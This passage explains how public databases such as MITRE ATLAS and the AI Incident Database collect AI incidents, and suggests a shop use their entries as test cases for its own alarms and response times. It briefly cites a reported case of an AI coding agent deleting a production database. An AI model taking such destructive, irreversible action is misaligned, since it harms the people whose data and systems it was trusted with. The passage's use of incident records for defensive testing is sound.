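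Public databases collect cases that no law requires anyone to report. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and accepts submissions. The AI Incident Database groups press reports by incident, which makes cases easy to find but also preserves early mistakes. One of its reports on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, though that day was a Saturday, and gives an expected recovery time of weeks, though Railway restored the data within days. Incidents that never reach the press are missing, so the shop can't use a count of entries to work out how often systems like its own fail. The entries are more useful as test cases. For each one, the shop can ask which of its alarms would have sounded and how long its staff would have taken to stop the damage.
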